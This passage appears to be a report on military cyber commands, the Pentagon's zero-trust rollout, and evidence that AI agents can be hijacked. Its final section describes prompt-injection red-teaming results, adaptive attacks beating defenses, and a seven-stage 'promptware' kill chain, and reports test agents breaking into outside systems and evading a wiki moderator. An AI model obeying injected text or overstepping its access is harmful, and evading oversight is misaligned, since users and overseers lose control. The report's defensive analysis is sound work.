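- Its leaders had failed or stolen. The Pentagon suspected problems with leadership, including likely corruption. The force's last commander had dropped out of sight in 2023, and a former deputy commander lost his job as defense minister.
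- It was a useless layer of management. Wuthnow prefers this explanation. Space and cyber staff kept doing the same jobs in the same places with little coordination between them, while the extra headquarters kept Xi further from sensitive programs.

Wuthnow's criticisms of the other theories are persuasive. He knows of no other case in which the Chinese military set up a major headquarters as a temporary measure, and its new logistics force managed without an incubator. The missing commander reappeared without facing charges, and the minister's offenses dated from a different job. Corruption had also damaged the Rocket Force, which survived. But Wuthnow is also inferring motives, and a headquarters could have been both redundant and embarrassing. He considers it reasonable to speculate that the force took some blame for the spy balloon that American forces shot down in February 2023.

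Analysts disagree about the rank of the successor forces. *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, places the new Aerospace and Cyberspace Forces level with the theater commands. Wuthnow puts them one level lower, and thinks this matters because the old force ranked equal to the theater commands, which made it harder for theater commanders to get its help.

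The new division of labor is also unclear from outside. According to Wuthnow, the Information Support Force handles network defense, and the Cyberspace Force handles offensive cyber and electronic warfare. Officially, the Cyberspace Force has a defensive role. Jiang (2024), in *Developing Cyberspace Force crucial for network protection*, reported Wu's explanation that it would help detect and counter intrusions and protect the country's "cyber sovereignty". If Wuthnow is right, China separated attack from defense in 2024, as Rumsfeld had done in 2004 before Gates recombined them.

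The war in Ukraine may have influenced the 2024 change. Wuthnow suggests that Russia's poor battlefield communications drew Chinese attention to the same danger at home, though he calls the idea speculative. Even if he is right, the lesson came from another country's war, so there is no starting date from which to calculate an adaptation lag.

China, like the United States, reorganized its forces before it revised its doctrine. The military began to overhaul its joint doctrine in late 2020, about five years after it created the support force. Wuthnow expects that the military will still need to add rules for how the new forces lend units to the theaters, and to practice them in large exercises.

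### Britain: doctrine first, command later

Britain set up its National Cyber Force in 2020 to conduct offensive cyber operations. The force is a partnership between the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies, chiefly GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The government announced it that November, and no single attack seems to have prompted it. Military and intelligence staff had already worked together on offensive cyber for years.

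In April 2023 the force published *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*, an unusually open account of how it works. Its central idea is the "doctrine of cognitive effect", in which operators try to change what an enemy thinks and does, not only break its computers. An extremist group whose messages go astray, for example, might start to suspect its own members. The people affected may never learn they were attacked, which helps keep the same methods usable. The force also promised that its operations would be accountable, precise and calibrated.

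The British paper was closer to Young's idea of doctrine than most government papers on cyberspace, because it explained how actions were supposed to produce results. It appeared about three years after the force was created. The internal American doctrine came almost three years after Cyber Command opened, and the public version more than four years after. But the British paper was written partly to reassure the public, and it left out operational details. Outsiders can't check whether its principles govern real operations.

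This time, the doctrine came before the new command. *The Time-Crunch for CyberEM Command's Challenges*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, traces the idea of merging cyber and electromagnetic warfare to British doctrine of 2018. Electromagnetic warfare includes jamming radios and finding enemy units by their signals, and it increasingly overlaps with hacking because so many military computers communicate by radio. In May 2025, seven years after that doctrine, the UK Ministry of Defence announced a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command. According to The Record's *UK military to establish new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command*, it would lead defensive operations and coordinate offensive ones with the National Cyber Force.

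Ministers told Parliament on July 1, 2025, that the command's parent organization, Strategic Command, would become the Cyber & Specialist Operations Command, and the change took effect on September 1. The Strategist's *Britain brings together cyber and EW. Australia, take note* (2025) welcomed the signal the new name sent but described little restructuring behind it.

The renamed Cyber & Specialist Operations Command (2025) disagreed, saying in a post marking its first 100 days that the transition was "more than just a change of name". It mentioned the launch of a Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force, which appears to be the body announced in May under a new title. The command has 26,000 people at 130 sites, according to the post, but they include medics, special forces and military attachés. The figures for new cyber specialists are much smaller. A direct entry scheme had produced 26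 graduates to defend military networks, and a bursary program was to expand to 500 students.

Chatham House's *CyberEM Command* (2025) also found that the command lacked people and doctrine, and expected it to reach initial capability by the end of that year. Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare* was blunter and found a "conceptual black hole" at the strategic level. The idea of combining cyber and electromagnetic warfare was seven years old, but Britain still had not settled what the combined force was for.

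### Japan: waiting for a law

Japan had something close to a cyber shock, though the public learned of it late. In August 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that in the autumn of 2020 the NSA had discovered Chinese military hackers in Japan's most sensitive defense networks. American officials considered the breach so serious that they flew to Tokyo to brief their counterparts in person. Japanese officials declined to confirm that any secrets had leaked.

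In March 2022 Japan's Self-Defense Forces opened a joint Cyber Defense Command with about 540 people. In December 2022, about two years after the reported discovery, Japan adopted a National Security Strategy that set the goal of matching or surpassing the leading Western countries in responding to cyberattacks. The strategy introduced "active cyber defense", under which the government could act against a serious threat before it did damage, even when the threat fell short of an armed attack.

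The strategy did not give anyone the power to do this. Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and its criminal law made no exception for officials who broke into a foreign server. In July 2023, ransomware (malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays) stopped container traffic at Nagoya, the country's busiest port, for more than two days. The government did not convene its expert panel on active cyber defense until June 2024. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the active cyber defense law on May 16, 2025, about 29 months after the strategy and 55 months after the reported NSA discovery.

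The law works roughly like this:

1. The government collects data on certain internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders. Software discards the contents of messages and keeps technical details such as network addresses.
2. Analysts use those details, along with reports from infrastructure companies, to find servers that attackers are using.
3. Police officers can then access such a server and disable it. If the attack is highly organized and appears to come from a foreign state, the prime minister can order the Self-Defense Forces to take part.
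4. An independent commission has to approve these steps in advance, except in emergencies, when officials notify it afterwards.

Japan's safeguards resemble the restraints in Obama's PPD-20 more than the faster American process that replaced it. Japan needed a law, and gave the police the leading role, because its constitution leaves little room for military force.

Japan's new cyber powers take effect in stages. A National Cybersecurity Office opened in July 2025 to coordinate the work. Under the law, the powers to disable servers had to take effect within 18 months, by November 2026, and the power to collect traffic data without a company's consent within another year. The military workforce has the latest target date, with the defense ministry planning to have about 4,000 cyber specialists by early 2028.

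The reported breach may have mattered less than the law's timing suggests. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and general worries about China had already pushed Japan toward a larger defense effort, and the 2022 strategy made changes well beyond cyberspace. American pressure probably helped too, since the United States shares secrets with Japan and has a strong interest in who else can read them.

### Many cyber commands, few capable ones

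By 2022 dozens of states had cyber commands, but only a few carried out the most significant operations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), which hosted Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, to discuss his book *No Shortcuts*. Nakayama's (2023) review of the book gives the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as examples of countries that actively conduct operations.

Smeets explains the gap with his PETIO framework, which stands for people, exploits, toolsets, infrastructure and organizational structure. An exploit is a way of using a flaw in a system, and a toolset is the software that turns exploits into a usable attack. Infrastructure includes the servers an attack comes from and the test networks where operators rehearse it. A government can create the organizational structure by decree. It can buy some exploits and tools, but it needs experienced people to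 use them, and Smeets considers people the most important element. Much of what they know about a target comes from months inside its network and is hard to write down or hand over. This fits Russia's experience in 2022, when intelligence agencies had most of the skill.

The number of capable states is probably somewhat higher than the public record suggests, because successful covert operations stay secret and researchers learn mostly about countries that get caught or publicize their operations. Britain isn't among Nakayama's examples, but its National Cyber Force claimed in 2023 to be conducting operations daily.

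In the dissertation *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces*, Blessing (2020) argues that older studies oversimplified how militaries adopt cyber forces by treating adoption as a single event. A typical statistical model predicts whether a country has a cyber force in a given year, and a more refined one estimates how long the country took to get one. Blessing instead uses a multistate survival model, which follows each country through several stages and estimates separately what speeds up or delays each move between them. A factor that leads a government to create a small cyber unit might have little effect on whether that unit becomes a full command.

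That approach suits the cases here because a count of cyber commands would record only a single date each for NATO and Russia. NATO opened a research center in 13 months but took more than ten years to get an operations center. Russia took about seven years to organize troops who then had little success in Ukraine.

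## SolarWinds and the move to zero trust, 2020 to 2026

By late 2020 Cyber Command had spent two years contesting Russian and Chinese hackers outside its own networks. That December a private security company, FireEye, found Russian hackers who had been inside the American government's networks for months. They had got in through a routine software update.

The Pentagon's main response was to adopt zero trust, a security design that assumes intruders are already inside the network and checks every user, device and request.

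### A trusted update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold a program called Orion that administrators use to monitor their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to GAO (2022). The intruders inserted their own code into the process SolarWinds used to build Orion. SolarWinds digitally signed the resulting update, as it did all its updates, and customers began installing it as routine maintenance in March 2020.

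GAO reported that an estimated 18,000 customers received the compromised software. The intruders broke further into only a small share of them, including nine federal agencies, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022).

A firewall was unlikely to stop the attack, because the update came from a known supplier with a valid signature and the customer had asked for it. Orion also needed wide access inside a network to do its job, so whoever controlled Orion had that access too. In this case, the standard advice to install updates promptly helped the intruders.

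FireEye, itself a victim, began investigating when staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account. On December 13, 2020, the day FireEye published its findings, CISA ordered federal agencies to take steps against further intrusion. Three days later the National Security Council activated a group to coordinate the government's response, as GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* describes.

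CISA's emergency directives bind civilian agencies, not the Pentagon, which said at the time that it had found no evidence of a compromise on its own networks. SolarWinds was still an indirect shock to the armed forces, because the Pentagon bought software the same way as the breached agencies and had built its defenses on the same assumption.

### One login, two designs

Suppose a malicious update like Orion's is on the laptop of the logistics officer at the army base. The officer inserts a smart card and asks to open the shared folder of delivery schedules.

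On a traditional network, a gateway at the perimeter checks the card and admits the laptop. The network then trusts the officer and the machine. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (2025) explains that they can move laterally from one system to another without further verification. While the officer works, the malware can look for the payroll server or probe the commander's computer. This design is reasonable only if attackers are outside the network, and agent.btz had already shown in 2008 that they might not be.

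Zero trust grants access only after checking the user's identity, the resources involved and the rules that apply to each request, according to the Department of Defense's *ZT Execution Roadmap*. The officer's request would go roughly like this:

1. An identity service checks the card and confirms that the officer still works in the supply office.
2. Another check covers the laptop, including whether the department manages it and whether its software is current. The poisoned update might pass, because its signature is valid.
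3. A rule compares the request with the officer's job. Supply officers may open delivery schedules, so the system connects the laptop to that folder only. The payroll server is in a separate small zone that the laptop can't reach. Engineers call this microsegmentation.
4. Software logs the session and compares it with the officer's usual behavior. If the laptop asks for 4,000 files at three in the morning, the system can demand the card again or cut the connection.
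5. The officer's next request goes through the checks again.

The intruder can still read the boot schedules, so zero trust limits the damage from a break-in but does not prevent all of it. The design also depends heavily on the identity service. In some of the SolarWinds break-ins, the intruders forged the digital tokens that such a service issues to logged-in users, which let them pose as almost anyone. A hijacked AI agent poses a similar problem because its requests come with valid credentials.

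### From executive order to strategy

President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity on May 12, 2021, five months after the discovery. It required civilian agencies to plan a move to zero trust and called for standards at least as strict for military and intelligence systems. It also provided for a board to review major incidents, starting with SolarWinds. According to HSToday's *GAO Reviews Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents*, the board did not yet exist in December 2021. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022, and the board first studied a newer software flaw.

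SolarWinds sped up a plan for zero trust that people inside the Pentagon already had, as agent.btz had done for Cyber Command. NIST had published a guide to the design in August 2020, four months before FireEye's discovery. The Pentagon released its first zero trust "reference architecture", a description of how the parts should fit together, on May 13, 2021. That was one day after Biden's order, so work on it must have started well before the order.

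In the defense authorization act of December 27, 2021, Congress gave the Pentagon's chief information officer and the head of Cyber Command 270 days to produce a zero trust strategy, principles and an architecture. In January 2022, about 13 months after the discovery, the chief information officer set up an office to coordinate the work. A second version of the architecture followed in July. The department issued its *Zero Trust Strategy* on October 21, 2022, about a month late, and released it to the public in November.

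The strategy is an aim with a long technical checklist attached, not doctrine. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the department and its partners had worked out 45 capabilities and divided them into smaller activities. The U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* puts the number of activities at 152. The "target level", the minimum that every part of the department must reach by the end of fiscal year 2027 (September 30, 2027), consists of 91 activities. The other 61 make up the "advanced level".

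The table shows the requirements as Randy Resnick, a senior adviser in the zero trust office, described them in December 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025). Operational technology means the equipment that controls physical processes, such as a base's water pumps.

| Systems | Level | Required outcomes | Deadline (end of fiscal year) |
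|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | Target | 91 | 2027 |
| Information technology | Advanced | 61 more | 2032 |
| Operational technology | Target | 84 | 2030 |
| Operational technology | Advanced | 21 | 2033 |
| Weapons and critical infrastructure | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet set |

Congress required the strategy and the plans, but the Pentagon chose the 2027 date and could presumably move it. Resnick called the deadlines "lines in the sand" and promised to hold people accountable, though he said the dates for operational technology might change.

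### How far the Pentagon has come

In February 2025, Colonel Gary Kipe, the zero trust office's chief of staff, said the department was 14 percent of the way to its 2027 goal. He called that "a good start, but far from being done", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025). By then, nearly half the time between the strategy and the deadline had passed.

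That appears to be the latest public department-wide percentage. Official figures for individual systems from the same months look much better. Thunderdome, a package of zero trust tools from DISA, the Pentagon's network agency, covered 85 of the 91 target activities by January 2025, according to the DoD Inspector General. That May, Arrington (2025) told Congress in *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence Posture of Department of Defense* that Thunderdome and the Navy's Flank Speed system had reached the advanced level and that a commercial system from Dell had reached the target level.

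Thunderdome's score measures what the tools can do where they are installed, while Kipe's percentage was an estimate for the whole department. The Pentagon had working products by 2025 but was far from having them everywhere. Progress may not be steady, because moving an agency onto a network that already has Thunderdome could complete dozens of activities at once. A figure of 14 percent at the halfway point therefore doesn't by itself mean that the department will miss the deadline.

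The plans were uneven too. The law gave each part of the department a year from the strategy's release to submit one. The Inspector General's auditors checked 11 of the 45 and found seven complete. The National Guard Bureau sent its plan 107 days late and left out most of the required contents, because its officials assumed that the Army and the Air Force would cover their systems. The Defense Legal Services Agency sent nothing because it was waiting for information from DISA, which hosted its systems. The Defense Media Activity couldn't give a schedule because it didn't know all the equipment it had.

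By 2026 officials were talking more about the pace of zero trust adoption than about the percentage completed. In March Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads both DISA and the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command, told senators that Thunderdome was "proven" and expanding rapidly as defense agencies moved onto a common network (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations*, 2026). Two days later Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told the House that her office was too focused on compliance as an output. In *Information Technology Posture of the Department of War* (2026), she promised "advanced approaches" to zero trust but gave no completion figure.

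Stanton was more cautious on November 20, 2026, with about ten months left. Harper (2026) reported in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* that Stanton asked the audience at a data conference whether anyone had actually operated a zero trust environment, and listed the appliances, firewalls and enforcement points that operators have to configure. Giving all that to a command and expecting it to cope "is a dream if you don't build the training mechanisms", he said. DISA was building the training alongside the system.

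*US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, December 3, 2026) covered a reported data breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud-computing platform, and cited experts who called zero trust a moving target. Zero trust assumes that breaches will happen, so a breach doesn't prove that the design failed. The more useful test is how far the intruders could move once they were in.

### What slowed the work

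Identity management has probably caused the most trouble. None of the later checks work unless the network can verify who is making a request, and the Pentagon's services and agencies have long kept separate directories of their people. In February 2025, Kipe listed two major deficiencies, identity tools and automated labeling of data by sensitivity, which lets a system control who may see a file. He hoped to have both capabilities by that September.

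In November 2026 DISA was still looking for a company to build a prototype of its next identity system. The existing system has a fragmented directory, and the link that lets people work across the services causes "severe latency", according to the solicitation described in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026). Its older authorization rules also can't evaluate a user's attributes as circumstances change, a capability central to zero trust. DISA calls identity the "critical first layer" of the design, but the department-wide identity service is due in September 2027, the same month as the zero trust deadline, so any delay in the identity work would leave no time to recover.

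Some users are also hard to identify because they lack the smart cards the military usually relies on. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles background checks, has about 1.4 million separate logons, many of them belonging to retirees, relatives or new government recruits without cards. In early 2026 its chief information officer, Jeanette Duncan, told a conference that the department had made another agency responsible for access without cards. MeriTalk reported that DISA had also received permission to move defense agencies to zero trust faster. Duncan still expected a mixture of old and new systems because "not everybody's on the cloud".

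Old systems persist partly because of budgets. At the March 2026 hearing, Senator Mike Rounds said that defense information technology had "long served as the bill payer" for nearer-term priorities, and that this had led to technical debt "of historic proportions", a backlog of outdated hardware and software. Engineers may have to rewrite a program that trusts everything on its own network so that it checks each request, or put a separate checkpoint in front of it.

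Letting each service choose its own tools had advantages in 2022. The Navy didn't have to wait for DISA, and a ship's network has different needs from a payroll office's. But Stanton now sees the resulting differences as a danger. He wants to automate changes to network settings and use AI agents in defense, because attackers with AI will move too fast for people working by hand. An automated change that is safe on one architecture could cut off a unit on another. He warned that the department won't move fast enough "if we don't standardize our architecture."

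It was also not always clear when a unit had finished. An Air Force review in April 2025 found "governance bottlenecks" and undefined criteria for completion, and produced 21 action items, according to the Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*. The Defense Department, under pressure to report 91 completed activities, could declare success early, as it did with Cyber Command's "full capability" in 2010.

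Civilian agencies, which the intruders breached in 2020, have also struggled to adopt zero trust. GAO's *Cybersecurity*, published in November 2026, found that almost all of the 22 agencies it reviewed had zero trust plans, but only five had addressed all the federal guidance it checked. Officials' reasons included limited staff and money. The review didn't cover the Pentagon, but the result suggests that military bureaucracy isn't the whole explanation for the delay.

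### Volt Typhoon and the systems that run bases

In May 2023 Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and its closest allies disclosed that a Chinese state group, which Microsoft called Volt Typhoon, had broken into American infrastructure, including in Guam. Guam has major air and naval bases that the United States would need in a war over Taiwan. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI reported in a joint advisory that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transportation and water organizations. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt them in a crisis, since the choice of targets made little sense as espionage.

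Volt Typhoon used little malware. It often got in through flaws in firewalls and routers, the devices that guard a network's perimeter, then worked with stolen administrator accounts and tools already on the machines. Security staff call this "living off the land". Scanners that look for malicious files have little to find, so defenders have to notice when a legitimate account behaves oddly, which zero trust is meant to catch.

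The intrusions added urgency because an intruder in a water or power system could stop a base from launching aircraft without accessing a military computer, whereas the Titan Rain intruders had only copied files.

The clearest related change in defense plans extends zero trust to operational technology. In November 2025 the Pentagon published its first zero trust guidance for these systems, with the 84 target outcomes in the table. The Air Force said soon afterwards that it would begin applying zero trust to the control systems on its bases, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Its chief information security officer, Aaron Bishop, warned that rules written for laptops and office networks can't simply be reused for these systems.

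One reason, Resnick said, is that an office network can cut off a suspicious laptop, but shutting down the controls for water or power because of an attack would be "a denial of service on yourself". Zero trust is even harder to apply to weapons. The zero trust office's director told the Inspector General's auditors that continuous verification could delay the release of a munition and make a mission fail.

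Congress ordered zero trust policies for operational technology and weapons in December 2021, 17 months before the public heard of Volt Typhoon, so the group doesn't explain the whole change. The Pentagon still hadn't finished the policies as of November 2024. The director said his office wanted a proven approach for ordinary computers first. After the audit, the department promised policies for operational technology by December 2025 and for infrastructure and weapons by December 2026. Volt Typhoon probably made it harder to postpone this work again.

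The new rules also don't cover the civilian utilities that sell power and water to many bases, because a Pentagon strategy can't make a utility change its network.

### Publishing a design and installing it

The Pentagon issued its zero trust strategy 22 months after FireEye's discovery and allowed almost five more years to install the minimum version, called the target level. That level is due about 81 months after the discovery, and the advanced level about 141 months after. Both deadlines are plans, and the state of the identity system makes the target-level deadline look optimistic for at least some parts of the department. A strategy for a new threat may take longer than 22 months, because work on the zero trust design had begun before the discovery.

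## The evidence that AI agents can be hijacked, 2022 to 2026

Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, when there were few AI agents to hijack. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison coined the term after a post on X, by analogy with SQL injection. At first it was mostly a way for users to make a chatbot ignore its developer's instructions.

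In February 2023 a team led by Kai Greshake showed that the user of an AI system could be the victim rather than the attacker. The team planted instructions in web pages, and Microsoft's Bing Chat took them in when it read the pages for a user. This is called indirect injection. One poisoned page can affect every user whose software reads it, with no extra work for the attacker. That October, researchers got similar results with text hidden in an image.

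These were still chatbots with a search tool. When developers gave models access to email, files and command lines, researchers started measuring how often an attack could make an agent do something harmful.

### The US government's test

CAISI published its first measurements on January 17, 2025. It used AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a messaging account and a bank. In each scenario, an agent gets an ordinary task and encounters data containing an attacker's instructions. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. CAISI tested an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, which was one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

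The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside, so an attack that worked only on the tasks it was written for would have failed. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time.

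The jump from 11 to 81 percent came from the new attacks, since the model was the same in both tests. The 11 percent measured how well the model resisted attacks its developers could have known about, while the 81 percent is closer to the success rate a motivated attacker could expect. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, though nobody had tuned them for those, so an attacker may not need to know much about the victim's office.

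CAISI also tested repeated attacks. A model's output varies between runs, so an attack that fails once may work later. Across five attacker tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate was 57 percent after one attempt and 80 percent after 25. The second figure would have been close to 100 percent if every attempt at every task had an independent 57 percent chance of success, so some tasks must have been much harder to trigger than others, though the average doesn't show which. The supply office gets a few dozen emails a day, which gives an outsider plenty of attempts.

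The US government published its own figures on the weakness that January, so later claims that the problem was unknown or only theoretical are hard to accept.

### Defenses that failed against a determined attacker

Researchers had meanwhile published many defenses, often reporting attack success rates close to zero. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers out of a model, and the rest to stop prompt injection.

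The team criticized most developers for testing their defenses against a fixed list of old attacks, when a real attacker would study the defense and adapt. To imitate such an attacker, the team used software that proposed an attack, scored the result, kept what worked and tried again. The team also used a competition that drew more than 500 people. The adapted attacks got past most of the 12 defenses more than 90 percent of the time.

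- Two defenses changed the prompt, either by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the outside text. AgentDojo's standard attacks had succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, and the adapted ones succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.
- Another trained the model on earlier attacks. Its failure rate went from a reported 2 percent to 96 percent.
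- Four used a separate detector to screen text. The adapted attacks beat three of them more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent of the time.
- One ran the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request, and raised an alarm if the agent took the same actions in both runs. Attacks succeeded 76 percent of the time without knowledge of this trick and 95 percent with it.

In a subset of scenarios that both people and software tried, the software succeeded in 69 percent, and the people, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

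The study favored the attackers in some ways. They had ample computing power, and in the detector tests they had access to the detector's confidence score, which someone emailing an army base would not see. Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors are useful against crude attacks. More importantly, all 12 defenses are meant to make a model behave or to spot an attack. None restricts what an agent can do with outside data even when the model has been fooled, as CaMeL does. The study gives strong evidence against relying on detection but little about restricting access.

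### How far success rates have fallen

In late 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, invited the public to attack 13 leading models for a share of $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios. For an attack to succeed in most scenarios, the agent had to do something harmful and give no sign of it in its final reply. People succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

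These rates aren't comparable with CAISI's 81 percent because they count every try by every participant, even practice runs that nobody submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks that participants did submit, about 13 percent succeeded. On the other hand, participants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that few real attackers would have. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are in a single exchange. Successes kept rising in step with attempts until the end, which suggests that participants hadn't run out of ideas.

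How easily an agent could be hijacked depended heavily on its model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. CAISI had separately found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were easier to trick into sending phishing emails or running malware than leading American models.

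Anthropic's figures for its own models show a steep fall in the success rate of hijacking attempts during 2026. In February its Claude Opus 4.6 model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The table compares Opus 4.6 and later models, using *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

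| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer, one attempt | 17.8% (Opus 4.6) | 0.43% (Mythos Preview) |
| Browsing the web, no safeguards | 80.41% (Opus 4.6) | 0.68% (Mythos Preview) |
| Browsing the web, with safeguards | 7.43% (Opus 4.6) | 0% (Mythos Preview) |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, after 15 attempts | 5.5% (Opus 4.8) | 2.0% (Opus 5) |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, which is a large improvement. But the scenarios weren't a random sample of all possible attacks, and even if they had been, no successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent. For an earlier test of its browser extension, Anthropic described an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work, whereas the jump to 81 percent in CAISI's tests came from new attacks.

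Newer models don't do better on every test. Anthropic said Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the model and its safeguards as less effective at blocking injections, and says Anthropic reported this quietly under a reassuring headline. The analysis found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Both accounts of Mythos 5 may be right if they rest on different tests, which would be a good reason not to rely on any single score.

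Independent testing has continued. Gray Swan ran its competition six times up to August 2026, and by November it was holding a three-week contest against agents as companies deploy them, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection.

Hijacking the best models through a web page seems to have gone from likely to rare in about a year, at least with known methods. Weaker and older models haven't improved alongside them. An armed force that installed an agent based on an early 2026 model would keep that model's weakness until it replaced the model.

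### Promptware

Success rates don't show what an attacker gains. Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has become a way of delivering malware, which they call "promptware". They split an attack into seven stages, adapted from the "kill chain" that security staff use to describe ordinary intrusions. In the supply office the stages would look like this:

1. Initial access: the hidden text in the boot seller's email enters the model's input.
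2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something its training would normally make it refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the hijacked model looks up which files and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the instructions survive into later sessions, either in a mailbox that the agent searches again or in the agent's long-term memory.
5. Command and control: the agent regularly fetches new instructions from the internet, so the attacker can change the plan.
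6. Lateral movement: the agent passes the instructions on, for example in emails that other offices' agents will read.
7. Actions on objective: the agent sends out the delivery schedule.

Attackers can skip stages. The simplest version of the boot attack uses only the first and last stages, plus the second if the model would otherwise refuse.

Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026. The total is 22, though the paper's abstract gives it as "at least twenty-one". No case got beyond five stages, and only two achieved command and control through prompts alone. In March 2024 researchers demonstrated a worm that copied itself from one AI email assistant to another.

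The trend is real but easy to overstate, because the paper covers prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations. Over the same three years, agents also gained tools that attackers could exploit, and more people were looking for vulnerabilities.

The fifth stage needs an outside connection, and the air gap mostly kept agent.btz from making one. Promptware can receive new instructions only if the agent is allowed to fetch untrusted text from the internet.

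### Attacks outside the laboratory

By mid-2026 criminals were trying prompt injection on real targets. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. These reports show that people are attempting the attacks, but not that they are making much money from them.

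Researchers also kept finding new attacks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four teams that broke agents in different ways within about ten days in July. One of them, Manifold Security, found that another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's email and calendar, because Claude's extension never checked that a click came from the user. The flaw was in the ordinary software around the model, so a robust model wouldn't have prevented it, but a developer can fix it like any other software bug.

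None of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues collected up to January 2026 had a military target. They involved commercial products such as Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and coding assistants. This is only weak evidence that military agents have not been hijacked, because armed forces rarely publicize such incidents. The fullest public account of agent.btz, for example, appeared three years after the infection.

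### Agents that misbehaved without an attacker

Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 weren't hijackings. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into outside systems. In September *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents had made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and had evaded its moderator. "Hijack" in that title means that the agents overran the website, not that an outsider had taken control of the agents.

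These incidents therefore aren't evidence of how easily an attacker can take over an agent. They might still lead to the same limits on what agents can reach.

### The dispute over a fix

The Decoder's headline suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in browsers. According to the same article, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued much the same that month. These views are compatible because attacks could rarely succeed even if nothing rules them out.

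The remaining risk matters more when an attacker gets more attempts. At a success rate of 0.5 percent, the lowest in Gray Swan's first competition, 1,000 emails would produce about five hijackings on average. Real attackers know less than the contestants did, but emails cost little to send. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

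He also worries that what happened with SQL injection could happen again as organizations build AI into most of their software. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, even though that flaw has a proper fix.

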